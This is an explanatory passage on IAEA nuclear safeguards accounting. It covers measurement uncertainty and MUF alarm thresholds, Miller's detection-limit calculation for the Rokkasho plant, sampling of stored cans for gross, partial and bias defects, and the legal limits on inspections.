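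Exemption is easier to reverse. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material that is still usable, up to a national total of one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined. Low-enriched uranium counts toward that total at much less than its full weight, so a state with no other exempted plutonium or enriched uranium could exempt almost 99 kg of uranium at 4.5% enrichment. The limit for natural uranium is ten tonnes.

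The IAEA can also exempt material because of its use, such as a few grams of plutonium in an instrument's sensor. The state must still keep track of exempted material, and must return it to the accounts before exporting it or before storing or processing it with safeguarded material. One company described by the IAEA owns many containers that shield radioactive sources with depleted uranium. It keeps its exempted containers in one accounting area and ships only containers from another.

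Some material also leaves through drains and chimneys. Operators may deduct these releases as measured discards, within limits agreed for the plant. Uranium caught in a filter does not qualify, because the operator can still recover it.

### Whose conditions apply

Many countries keep a second set of accounts for their suppliers. A government that sells uranium or nuclear equipment may require the buyer to account for it separately, report regularly and accept other safeguards if the IAEA's ever stop applying. These conditions, called obligations, stay with the material after delivery. One batch can carry several if, for example, one country mined the uranium and another enriched it.

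Once uranium from two suppliers has passed through the same process line, no measurement can show which atoms came from which supplier. Accountants therefore assign each supplier's conditions, called obligations, to an equivalent quantity of uranium. The IAEA does not need to know these obligations to decide whether any material is missing.

Obligations can be stricter than a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which permits military uses such as submarine propulsion. *Enhancing Transit Matching Outcomes Using Objective Data Analytics*, a paper on American exports, describes agreements that prohibit all military use. It also says that the United States relies on the IAEA's matching process to confirm that its exports have arrived.

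A supplier can confirm that its material arrived and still not know where it is ten years later. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Agencies Have Limited Ability to Account for, Monitor, and Evaluate the Security of U.S. Nuclear Material Overseas* (2011) that the government had no complete, current inventory of American nuclear material abroad by country, facility and quantity. When Congress asked about highly enriched uranium in 1992, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg exported, or about 7%.

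The other 93% was not necessarily missing, since the countries that held it may have had good accounts and the IAEA may have inspected it. But INFCIRC/153 generally forbids the IAEA to pass one state's safeguards information to another, so the United States could not simply get the list from the IAEA. Its agreements generally allowed it to request inventories from its partners, but the auditors found that it had not done so systematically. It reconciled its figures every year with only five partners.

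## When missing material is more than measurement error

The invented fuel plant's accounts came up 1.3 kg short. To judge whether that is alarming, an inspector needs to know how much material unaccounted for (MUF) would vary if nothing were missing. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, or σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

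### Where the uncertainty comes from

When an operator measures a drum of uranium powder, the scale may read slightly high, the sample may be richer than the rest of the drum, and the laboratory would get a slightly different answer if it repeated the analysis.

The size of each error depends on the material. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), a set of benchmarks for individual measurements, describes sampling error as negligible for finished fuel pellets because the pellets, unlike waste, are very uniform.

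A random error changes from one measurement to the next, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards. A systematic error, such as one caused by a badly calibrated scale, stays the same over a series of measurements. The difference matters a great deal when an operator adds up measurements from many containers.

Suppose the invented plant receives its uranium in 15 containers of about 20 kg each, and the random error for one container has a standard deviation of 40 g. Some results are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of containers:

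**40 g × √15 ≈ 155 g**

The calibration of the scale may also be wrong, by an amount with a standard deviation of 16 g per container. This error has the same size and direction for every container, so nothing cancels:

**16 g × 15 = 240 g**

The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the combined error for all the receipts is √(155² + 240²) g, or about 0.29 kg. The calibration error is smaller than the random error for a single container but larger for the total. If the operator made every measurement four times, the random error would halve, but the calibration error would still be 240 g, so the combined error would fall only to about 0.25 kg.

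Operators look for systematic errors by measuring reference materials whose uranium content they know. They can then recalibrate the instrument or correct the results, although some unknown bias always remains. In its glossary, the IAEA distinguishes systematic errors that last for only part of the period under study from those that last throughout. If the plant recalibrated its scale every month, each month would have a new calibration error, and these errors would partly cancel over a year.

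The uncertainty of the whole balance comes from combining the uncertainties of all its entries in the same way. The standard deviations here are invented, like the balance.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) | Standard deviation (kg) | Standard deviation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 120.0 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Receipts, as the plant measured them | 299.4 | 0.29 | 0.0841 |
| Shipments | 290.0 | 0.28 | 0.0784 |
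| Waste | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 126.1 | 0.16 | 0.0256 |
| **Total of the squares** | | | **0.2506** |

The square root of 0.2506 is 0.50, so the standard deviation of MUF, written σMUF, is about 0.5 kg. The operator subtracts shipments and waste when calculating MUF, but still adds their squared uncertainties, because an error in either can push MUF up or down. The 2 kg of waste adds more uncertainty than the 120 kg in the opening inventory because waste is so hard to measure.

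This calculation assumes that the five errors are independent. If the plant weighs receipts and shipments on the same scale, a scale that reads high inflates both, and most of the error cancels in the balance. Less of the error cancels at a reprocessing plant, because it measures dissolved fuel coming in and purified plutonium going out with different equipment.

σMUF covers measurement errors but not copying mistakes. J. T. Markin, in the training manual that Pillay compiled, adds that the amount of material stuck in pipes and ducts can change between inventories, particularly if staff clean the equipment at irregular intervals. A MUF too large for measurement error to explain can therefore still have an innocent cause.

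### False alarms and missed losses

An inspector testing a balance assumes that nothing is missing unless MUF exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. The inspector can raise a false alarm when nothing is missing, or miss a real loss. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed losses more common. The only way to make both errors rarer is to reduce σMUF.

The traditional standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and requires a 95% chance of detection. On a normal curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If nothing is missing, the average MUF is zero, so the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is:

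**Alarm threshold = 1.645 × σMUF**

Now suppose that someone has taken an amount L. MUF still varies by the same σMUF, but around L instead of zero. If L equalled the threshold, MUF would fall below it half the time and the inspector would miss half of such losses. To exceed the threshold 95% of the time, L has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

**Smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29 × σMUF**

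The table applies this test to the invented MUF of 1.3 kg, for the plant with σMUF of 0.5 kg and for one whose measurements are half as precise.

| | σMUF = 0.5 kg | σMUF = 1.0 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | 0.82 kg | 1.65 kg |
| Result for a MUF of 1.3 kg | Alarm | No alarm |
| Chance of a MUF this large if nothing is missing | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance of an alarm if 1.3 kg really is missing | 83% | 37% |
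| Smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection | 1.65 kg | 3.29 kg |

At the more accurate plant, measurement error alone would produce such a shortfall about once in 200 balances. If theft is very rare, most alarms will still come from measurement error or unmeasured material in the equipment, so an alarm does not mean that theft is 99.5% likely.

The less accurate plant passes the test, but this is weak evidence that all the uranium is there, because the test would miss a loss of 1.3 kg at that plant almost two times out of three.

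The choice of threshold can also decide the result. The IAEA says that inspectors typically set limits at two or three standard deviations on either side of zero, depending on how many false alarms they will accept. If σMUF is 0.5 kg, these limits are ±1.0 kg and ±1.5 kg, so a MUF of 1.3 kg exceeds the first limit but not the second.

The IAEA must investigate every alarm, so it has a reason to prefer fewer. If it tested 200 balances with no real loss at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would expect ten false alarms. Its glossary gives 1% as a typical rate. At that rate it would expect two, but the smallest loss it had a 95% chance of detecting would rise from 3.29 to 3.97 standard deviations.

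The result also depends on a good estimate of σMUF. Inspectors traditionally treat the estimate as exact. If it is too low, they will accuse honest plants, and if it is too high, they will accept shortfalls they should question. An operator with something to hide would benefit from claiming its measurements were poor. The IAEA therefore calculates σMUF itself and compares it with international standards.

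To detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg), a plant needs a σMUF of no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kg. *Safeguards Inventory and Process Monitoring Regulatory Comparison* (Cavaluzzi and Gibbs, 2013), a report for Brookhaven National Laboratory, uses the same condition with the divisor rounded to 3.3. The limit is the same for a plant of any size.

### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

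In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this reasoning to Rokkasho, the large reprocessing plant in Japan. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, published his paper, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to Lyman, Miller used the IAEA's formula for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect, which is 3.29 times the relative measurement uncertainty times the amount of plutonium processed between inventories.

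Miller assumed an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year. His result implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant annually:

**3.29 × 0.01 × about 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg**

An alarm would sound when MUF passed 123 kg. A loss would have to reach 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, to trigger that alarm 95% of the time. Lyman instead describes 246 kg as the loss that would have to be exceeded before anyone could conclude, with 95% certainty, that material was missing, but the threshold for an alarm is half that.

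With σMUF at about 75 kg, a loss of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%, so the test is almost useless for detecting it. To detect such a loss reliably with one balance a year, Rokkasho would need an overall uncertainty of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of what Miller assumed.

Accepting more false alarms, as Lyman recommends, would not help much. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection would still be about 186 kg.

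### The measurement standards

The 1% in Miller's calculation is one of several standards the IAEA set in the 1970s, based on what different kinds of plant could then achieve. Each standard gives the expected standard deviation of a balance as a percentage of the material. The last column of the table shows how much material one balance could cover, by Miller's formula, before the loss of a significant quantity became too small to detect reliably. The uranium figures assume low-enriched material and apply the percentage to the uranium-235.

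| Type of plant or store | Standard uncertainty | Most material one balance could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 486 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 243 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

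About 170 tonnes of reactor fuel at 4.5% enrichment would contain the 7.6 tonnes of uranium-235. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs modelled fuel plants with capacities from 48 to 2,000 tonnes of uranium a year, based on operating and planned plants. By this arithmetic, the smallest could meet the goal with an annual balance, but the largest would miss it by a wide margin. For reprocessing, they considered plants handling 25 to 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At Rokkasho's ratio of plutonium to fuel, about 26 tonnes of spent fuel would contain 243 kg of plutonium.

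The IAEA still uses these percentages to limit the uncertainty of a whole balance, but they are of little help in finding the cause of a poor result. The international target values, which the agency first issued in 1993, cover individual measurements, such as one laboratory result for one sample. They give separate figures for random and systematic error for each method.

IAEA analysts derive the first estimates from a database of more than 30 years of measurements, which pairs each inspector's result with the value the state declared. Outside experts then review the estimates. The values describe what an ordinary plant laboratory or an inspector in the field should be able to achieve, and they are targets rather than legal requirements. Because they come from comparisons of real results, they should also capture errors whose causes nobody has identified.

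An operator or inspector cannot tell from a target value alone what loss a plant could detect. They have to combine the target values with the amounts of material and work out which systematic errors the measurements share, as in the invented balance.

The unchanged 1% standard for reprocessing is weak evidence that measurements have improved little. Lyman argued in 2005 that it was perhaps the best sign of this, since the standard had also been 1% in Miller's time. But the IAEA says that it has never revised these standards and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago, so the figure would have stayed at 1% either way. Rokkasho may well do better than the standard, but even half that uncertainty would leave a detection limit of 123 kg.

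### Closing the balance every week

Miller listed three improvements that could change his assessment: lower measurement uncertainty in the chemical process, more accurate measurements of plutonium in waste, and closing the material balance every week instead of every year. The last is a form of near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps detailed, current records of the material and its measurement uncertainties and makes them available to the IAEA almost immediately.

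More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through the plant between them, so the measurement errors are smaller in kilograms. In a week, Rokkasho would process about 144 kg of plutonium. With an uncertainty of 1%, the smallest sudden loss that the test would reliably find is:

**3.29 × 0.01 × 144 kg ≈ 4.7 kg**

This is below one significant quantity, and a weekly balance is frequent enough for the one-month goal. But the figure leaves out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the beginning and end of the week. According to Lyman, a full physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, including preparation and cleaning, so the operator cannot do one every week. For the weekly balance, the operator has to rely on measurements or estimates of material inside running equipment.

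Suppose the plant's tanks and pipes contained 200 kg of plutonium, and the operator measured this to within 1% each time. The opening and closing inventories would each have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and the week's transfers about 1.4 kg. The square root of the sum of their squares gives a σMUF of about 3.2 kg, and so a detection limit of more than 10 kg. Most of the uncertainty would now come from the inventories, so closing the balance daily would not help.

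Frequent testing also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an honest plant ran 52 independent weekly tests at a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, inspectors would have to lower the weekly rate to about 0.1%. That would raise the detection limit from 4.7 kg to about 6.8 kg, even with perfect inventories.

Lyman doubts that the method works as well in practice, because of a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2001, the plant's operator, BNFL, and the European safeguards authority, Euratom, described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. Yet a leak of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for about eight months, until the plant's safeguards staff saw an anomaly in March 2005.

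The leak was in a pipe feeding the tank where the plant first measured the dissolved fuel, so balances that began at that tank may not have included the lost plutonium. The case is better evidence that an operator's accounts can fail to cover part of a plant than that weekly balances are too inaccurate.

### Slow losses

A thief or a government could also take 8 kg over a year, at about 150 g a week. Even if the inventories were measured perfectly, the standard deviation of Rokkasho's weekly balance would be roughly ten times that amount, so no single week would look unusual.

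The simplest test for such a loss is to add up the weekly MUFs, as authorities already do with yearly ones. Errors in all but the first and last inventories cancel out of this total, because the closing inventory of one week is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator overestimates the plutonium in the tanks on Friday, MUF will be too low for the week just ended and too high by the same amount for the next.

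The errors in measuring transfers do not disappear in this way. If they were entirely random, the standard deviation for 52 weeks would be 1.4 kg times the square root of 52, or about 10 kg, and the smallest loss the test would reliably detect would be about 34 kg. If they were entirely systematic, the weekly errors would add up directly, giving a standard deviation of about 75 kg, and the smallest detectable loss would return to Miller's 246 kg. A real plant would fall between these figures. In either case, weekly accounting can make a sudden loss of 8 kg detectable, but not a slow loss of the same amount.

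More elaborate tests, called sequential tests, check the results after every balance. One common version resets the running total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that apparent gains early in the year cannot hide a loss that begins later. Such a test can detect a large, steady loss months before the annual inventory, but it cannot distinguish constant theft from a constant instrument bias.

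Cavaluzzi and Gibbs cite the IAEA's record of confirmed trafficking cases, in which most seizures of stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium between 1993 and 2007 involved less than 100 g, and the largest seizure of plutonium was 363 g. They knew of no evidence that accounting at the original sites had detected any of the losses before the material turned up for sale. No realistic material balance at a large bulk plant would detect a theft of 100 g, so stopping repeated small thefts depends mainly on guards, searches and controls on staff.

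They favour process monitoring, in which the operator frequently checks small parts of the process. A loss of 1 kg might be obvious in one tank but invisible in a balance for the whole plant. They found that process monitoring detects losses sooner and can detect smaller ones. They compared American, Russian and Chinese regulations, but only those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated how large a loss such a check should detect, so they could not fully assess the costs and benefits of process monitoring.

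### The dispute over the detection goals

Miller treated the IAEA's goals as criteria that a plant must meet for safeguards to count as effective. He argued that international safeguards would not be credible otherwise, and that strict goals would also push governments to keep accounts good enough to deter domestic thieves. Lyman goes further and would forbid the commercial separation and use of plutonium unless inspectors could give highly credible assurances that they would detect every significant diversion in time.

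The IAEA once openly acknowledged the gap by using a relaxed "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at a particular plant could realistically detect. A plant with worse measurements therefore had an easier goal. The revised safeguards criteria of 1991 no longer mentioned the goal. Some people saw this as a move to stricter standards, while Lyman suggested that it could also be a way of concealing poor performance.

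National regulators have made a similar choice. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs found that the American, Russian and Chinese rules all limited the uncertainty of a balance to a percentage of the plant's annual throughput. A larger plant could therefore have a larger uncertainty in kilograms and still comply. In their models of three types of plant, a plant that met these limits could generally detect the loss of a significant quantity only at throughputs well below normal. Cavaluzzi and Gibbs recommended fixed limits in kilograms instead.

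The IAEA generally does not expect accounting to detect every loss by itself. Its accounting handbook calls accounting the fundamental safeguards measure, with containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and sensors) as important complements. Its glossary adds that the best combination of these measures meets the safeguards objectives at acceptable cost and with minimal intrusion into plant operations. BNFL took a similar position after the leak at Thorp. Its review said the accounting system existed to provide overall balances and was not designed to follow material in near real time.

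Miller's calculation shows that an annual balance at a plant of Rokkasho's size cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg, or even of 80 kg, at any alarm threshold. The cameras at the exits and the radiation detectors along the process, which the calculation leaves out, might still reveal someone taking 8 kg.

Because safeguards have several layers, a weak balance does not by itself make the whole system ineffective, but this argument does not show how effective the system is. Suppose the cameras and sensors had a 90% chance of detecting the removal of 8 kg, and the annual balance had an independent 6% chance. Together they would have a 90.6% chance, so nearly all the protection would come from the cameras and sensors. If the cameras and sensors failed, the balance would be a poor substitute, and measuring the plant's contents again would not settle whether 8 kg had been removed.

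The layers may also fail together. Lyman quotes members of the team that designed safeguards for Rokkasho, who considered "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the government and the operator the most important factor in their success. The IAEA also shares a laboratory at the site with the operator, and Lyman sees this as an opportunity for tampering. A government that had decided to divert plutonium would have reason to stop cooperating or to interfere with the samples. Inspectors would notice open obstruction, but secret tampering in the laboratory could corrupt the measurements they use to check the operator's accounts.

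## How inspectors check a declared inventory

About once a year, IAEA inspectors visit a plant while its operator takes the physical inventory, and check the result independently. Suppose a plutonium fuel plant stores 1,000 cans of oxide powder, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. The total is 800 kg, or 100 significant quantities, and the inspectors want to know whether 8 kg is missing.

### Checking the plant against its design

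The work starts long before the annual visit. Under the IAEA's INFCIRC/153, a state must describe each new facility to the agency as early as possible before nuclear material enters it. The description covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route the material takes and the methods for measuring it. The IAEA uses this information to set the boundaries of the accounting areas, choose measurement points and decide where to put seals and cameras. In 1992, the IAEA's Board asked states to start providing design information when they decide to build a plant. Until then, many had to send it only 180 days before the first material arrived.

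Inspectors can visit to check the description, normally with a week's notice. They walk through the building with the drawings and look for pipes, tanks or doors missing from them. At a reprocessing plant they need to do much of this during construction, because the operator later closes most of the pipework behind thick concrete and nobody can safely go behind it once the plant is running.

If a pipe bypasses a measurement point, the operator can correctly measure everything that passes that point and still have an incomplete account. Inspectors therefore return during the plant's life, and the operator must report relevant modifications early enough for the IAEA to adjust its checks. A state that considers some drawings especially sensitive can have inspectors study them on its own premises instead of sending the drawings to Vienna.

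The IAEA (2026) reports that it had not carried out a design check at IFEP, an Iranian enrichment plant. The agency cancelled a visit there in June 2025. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" because of the attacks on the country and continuing threats. On 6 February, the agency asked to reschedule the visit.

### Auditing the records

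At the invented plant, the inspectors first compare the state's reports to the IAEA with the plant's ledger, and the ledger with the weighing slips and laboratory results behind it. They also update the book inventory to the day of the visit to account for any receipts and shipments since the last report.

INFCIRC/153 requires the operator to keep these records for at least five years. It also requires operating records, which include instrument calibrations, estimates of measurement error and an account of how staff took the inventory. Operating records help inspectors check the accounts against other evidence. For example, a reactor that has run at high power for a year should have produced a corresponding amount of plutonium.

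Suppose the audit finds no mistakes. The books show 1,000 cans and 800 kg, the operator's inventory list shows the same, and MUF is zero. The accounts would look the same if the operator had removed 8 kg and kept reporting 0.8 kg for every can, so the inspectors have to open the store and measure.

### How many cans to test

The operator gives the inspectors a list of every can, with its number, location and weight, before they choose which cans to test. Staff normally stop moving material while the inspectors work. The inspectors count all the cans and compare their identification numbers with the list.

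Inspectors measure the contents of only a random sample of cans, because measurement is slow. The sample has to be random because an operator who could predict which cans would be measured could make sure those were full.

The size of the sample depends on how many cans someone would have to falsify to hide the loss of one significant quantity. Emptying ten cans of 0.8 kg would remove 8 kg. If the inspectors test *n* cans out of *N*, each empty can has a chance of 1 − *n*/*N* of escaping the sample. The chance that all *d* of the empty cans escape is approximately:

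**β = (1 − n/N)^d**

Here β is the chance of missing the falsification that the inspectors are willing to accept. Solving for *n* gives the formula for the sample size:

**n = N(1 − β^(1/d))**

For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05:

**n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259 cans**

Inspectors would need to test about 206 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can, and about 369 for a 99% chance. The formula slightly overstates how many cans are needed, because each full can the inspectors test leaves fewer cans that could be the empty ones. With 259 cans, the exact chance of missing all ten empty ones is 4.9%.

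The number of cans inspectors must test grows in proportion to the size of the store, because the amount of missing material they need to detect stays at 8 kg. If the store held 10,000 of the same cans, someone would still need to empty only ten to take that amount, and the inspectors would have to test about 2,590, still 26% of the store. An opinion poll, by contrast, needs hardly more people in a large country than in a small one.

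Inspectors must check an even larger share when the items are larger. Two spent fuel assemblies can contain one significant quantity of plutonium, so for a pool of 1,000 assemblies, *d* is 2 and the formula gives a sample of 776. Inspectors can check that many only if they have a very quick test for each assembly.

A store usually contains several kinds of item, so inspectors group similar items and sample each group separately. Suppose the plant also has smaller cans of 0.2 kg. A falsifier would have to empty 40 of these to obtain 8 kg, so the inspectors need to test only about 7% of them. If the falsifier instead emptied five large cans and twenty small ones, which also adds up to 8 kg, the chance of escaping detection would be 0.74⁵ × 0.93²⁰, again about 5%. The formula gives the same protection however the falsifier divides the 8 kg between the groups.

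These figures assume that a test always recognises an empty can. If the instrument missed one in five empty cans, testing 259 cans would give roughly a 90% chance of detection instead of 95%.

### Three sizes of falsification

Someone falsifying an inventory could take a little material from many cans instead of emptying a few, and an instrument that easily detects an empty can may miss one that is slightly short. Inspectors therefore look for three sizes of falsification. A gross defect is an item that is missing, empty or filled with something else. A partial defect is an item with a substantial part of its material missing. A bias defect is an item whose contents the operator has overstated by only a small fraction.

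The table shows how a loss of 8 kg could be spread over the 1,000 cans, and how many cans inspectors would have to test for a 95% chance of including at least one false can.

| Amount missing from each false can | Type of defect | False cans | Cans to test | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | Gross | 10 | 259 | Quick radiation check |
| Half | Partial | 20 | 139 | Weighing and a neutron measurement |
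| One tenth | Partial | 100 | 30 | Weighing and a more careful neutron measurement |
| One hundredth | Bias | 1,000 | 3 | Precise weighing and laboratory analysis |

The smaller the amount missing from each can, the fewer cans the inspectors need to test, but the better each measurement has to be. In the last row every can is short, so one perfect measurement would be enough. But real measurements have errors, so the inspectors need several to be confident that a 1% difference is real.

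Inspectors do not know which kind of falsification to expect, so they combine the tests. They check a large number of cans quickly, measure some of those more accurately and send samples from a few to a laboratory. At ten minutes a can, quick checks of 259 cans would take one team more than five working days.

Hand-held gamma-ray detectors suit the quick check. Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector can distinguish them from other materials in seconds or minutes. It can also estimate the enrichment of uranium. But dense material absorbs its own gamma rays, so the detector mostly picks up those from the outer layer. Inspectors therefore can't tell from the reading alone how much uranium the can contains.

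Inspectors usually check spent fuel by looking down into the storage pool. Intensely radioactive fuel makes the water around it glow faintly, an effect called Cherenkov radiation. With a viewing device that amplifies the glow, an inspector on the bridge above the pool can check many assemblies in a day without anyone moving them. The glow shows that an object is probably irradiated fuel, but it is poor evidence that every rod is in place.

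To find a partial defect, inspectors need an instrument that measures quantity. Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, occasionally split on their own and release two or more neutrons at almost the same moment. A neutron coincidence counter surrounds the can with detectors and counts neutrons that arrive together, to exclude most of the background. Inspectors combine this count with a gamma-ray measurement of the isotopes to calculate the total plutonium. Uranium releases too few neutrons on its own for this method, so the instrument used for uranium contains a neutron source that makes some of the uranium-235 split.

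Neutron counters are typically accurate to a few per cent or somewhat better, which is not accurate enough to find a bias defect in a single can. To find one, inspectors weigh the powder precisely and have a small sample analysed, often at the IAEA's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna. A chemist dissolves the sample, adds a known amount of a plutonium isotope that is rare in it, and measures the ratio of the isotopes with a mass spectrometer. The ratio shows how much plutonium the sample contained, to within a few tenths of a per cent or better.

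Laboratory analysis is slow because it requires packaging radioactive material and shipping it across borders. It is also scarce. In 2023, the IAEA collected 565 samples of nuclear material from all the plants it inspected. Each sample has to represent the whole can, so INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors watch as the operator takes it and obtain a duplicate.

### Comparing two sets of measurements

For each can they test, the inspectors first compare the operator's figure with their own. If the difference is much larger than the errors of both measurements could explain, they measure the can again and ask the operator for an explanation.

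Inspectors also average the differences between the operator's figures and their own, because misstatements too small to detect in one can may show up in the average. Suppose they measure 30 cans, and random errors give the difference for each can a standard deviation of 8 g. A calibration error shared by all the cans adds a further uncertainty of 2.4 g. The operator's figures are on average 8 g higher than the inspectors'.

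For any one can, a difference of 8 g would be unremarkable. But averaging over 30 cans reduces the random error to 8 ÷ √30, or about 1.5 g. Combined with the calibration error, the uncertainty of the average is:

**√(1.5² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.8 g**

The average difference is almost three times its standard deviation. Multiplied by 1,000 cans, it suggests that the operator has overstated the inventory by about 8 kg, with a standard deviation of 2.8 kg. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold would be 4.6 kg, so this result would set off an alarm. Measuring 300 cans instead of 30 would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the calibration error would stay the same.

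The operator's MUF was zero. If the inspectors use their own estimate of the inventory, 792 kg, MUF becomes 8 kg. Safeguards statisticians call this adjusted figure MUF − D, where D is the estimated effect on MUF of the differences between the operator's and inspectors' measurements (here −8 kg). An operator who removes plutonium and leaves the records alone creates a positive MUF, while one who falsifies the records creates a difference between the measurements. Someone who does some of each could keep both below their alarm thresholds, so inspectors need the adjusted figure, which adds the two effects together.

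An alarm of this kind can occur even if no one has lied, because the powder may have absorbed moisture since the operator weighed it or one of the laboratories may have a faulty calibration. The inspectors can analyse further samples and test both parties' instruments against a reference material before they accuse anyone.

The comparison is only useful if the two sets of measurements are independent. If the inspectors weigh the cans on the operator's scale, any error in the scale affects both results and disappears from the difference. INFCIRC/153 therefore allows them to bring their own equipment, check the operator's calibrations and have the IAEA's standard samples analysed at the plant. It does not let them run the plant or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator to open a can or move a fuel assembly.

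After its checks, the IAEA reports its findings to the state. Its technical conclusion for each accounting area is how much material is unaccounted for over the period and how accurate that figure is.

### Ad hoc, routine and special inspections

The yearly verification is a routine inspection. During routine inspections, inspectors may examine the records, but they may go only to strategic points, which are places the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. An inspector at the invented plant could not insist on entering a locked room next to the store unless it was a strategic point.

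Ad hoc inspections take place mainly before the state and the IAEA have agreed on a list. Inspectors use them to check the state's initial report and any changes since, and may go wherever the report or their inspections indicate there is nuclear material. The IAEA can also make ad hoc inspections of material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.

If the IAEA considers the state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may cover places beyond those agreed or involve more inspection than normal. It must first consult the state, and any extra access requires the state's agreement. A dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand immediate action if it decides the matter is essential and urgent. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the IAEA has hardly used the power since.

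The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. In that time an operator could tidy up records, although falsifying a large store convincingly would be much harder. The IAEA may also carry out some routine inspections at random without notice, but it should tell the state the general periods when it can expect them.

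Inspectors make short-notice visits because the yearly verification covers only what is in the plant on that day, and a fuel plant may receive and ship many times its inventory in a year. At some plants, the operator records receipts and production in a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at random with a few hours' notice to compare the entries with the material. The operator has to make each entry before knowing whether anyone will come to check it, so a false entry always carries some risk of being caught. In states where the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can replace some of its scheduled inspections with these visits.

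States can also refuse individual inspectors. The IAEA must send the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. It may object without giving a reason, even years after accepting an inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. The Director General can take the matter to the Board only if repeated refusals would impede inspections. This gives a government a lawful way to remove the people who know its plants best, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in 2023.

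### Limits on inspection effort

The states that negotiated INFCIRC/153 also limited how much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out. Inspection is measured in days on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours. Facilities with no more than five effective kilograms of material can receive at most one routine inspection a year. For larger ones, the limit depends on the type of plant and on *E*, the greater of its inventory and yearly throughput in effective kilograms.

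| Facility | Maximum inspector-days a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 | 50 days at any size |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium above 5% | 30 × √E, or 450 if that is more | About 2,600 days for 7,480 kg of plutonium a year, as in Miller's Rokkasho calculation |
| Any other plant | 100 + 0.4 × √E | 118 days for 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5% |

The limits favour the most sensitive material, as the IAEA's detection goals do. But they grow with the square root of the amount of material, while the number of cans to test grows in proportion to the number in the store. If the invented plant had an inventory of 800 kg and a throughput below that, its limit would be about 850 days. Doubling the inventory would double the number of cans to test but raise the limit by only 41%.

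These are maximums, and the IAEA must keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards. The limits for individual plants add up to a total for the country, and the agency can move effort between plants within that total. A state that thinks the IAEA is concentrating too heavily on particular facilities can ask for consultations.

### A year of inspections

According to El Balad, the nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025 took place at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Besides inventory checks, the IAEA counts visits to verify design information and visits under the Additional Protocol. The year before, it made more than 3,150 verifications at over 1,380 places. The interruption of inspections in Iran may explain part of the decrease in verifications.

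In 2023, the most recent year with an exact figure, IAEA inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, or about four and a half days on each. These are calendar days, so they do not correspond exactly to the inspector-days in the limits. The average was about 11 days for each of roughly 1,300 places, but many of those places hold very little material, and a large plutonium plant takes far more time.

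An older IAEA fact sheet, from when 183 states had agreements in force, put the material under safeguards at 212,814 significant quantities. The total has probably risen since. The IAEA reported in its summary for 2024 that the amounts of material and the number of facilities were still increasing.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the agency's regular operating budget. Dividing this by the older total of 212,814 significant quantities gives about €800 a year for each one. That figure covers laboratories, equipment and analysis in Vienna as well as inspections. It excludes voluntary contributions and most of the cost to operators and national authorities, who pay for their own accounting. The IAEA does pay for any extra measurements its inspectors request.

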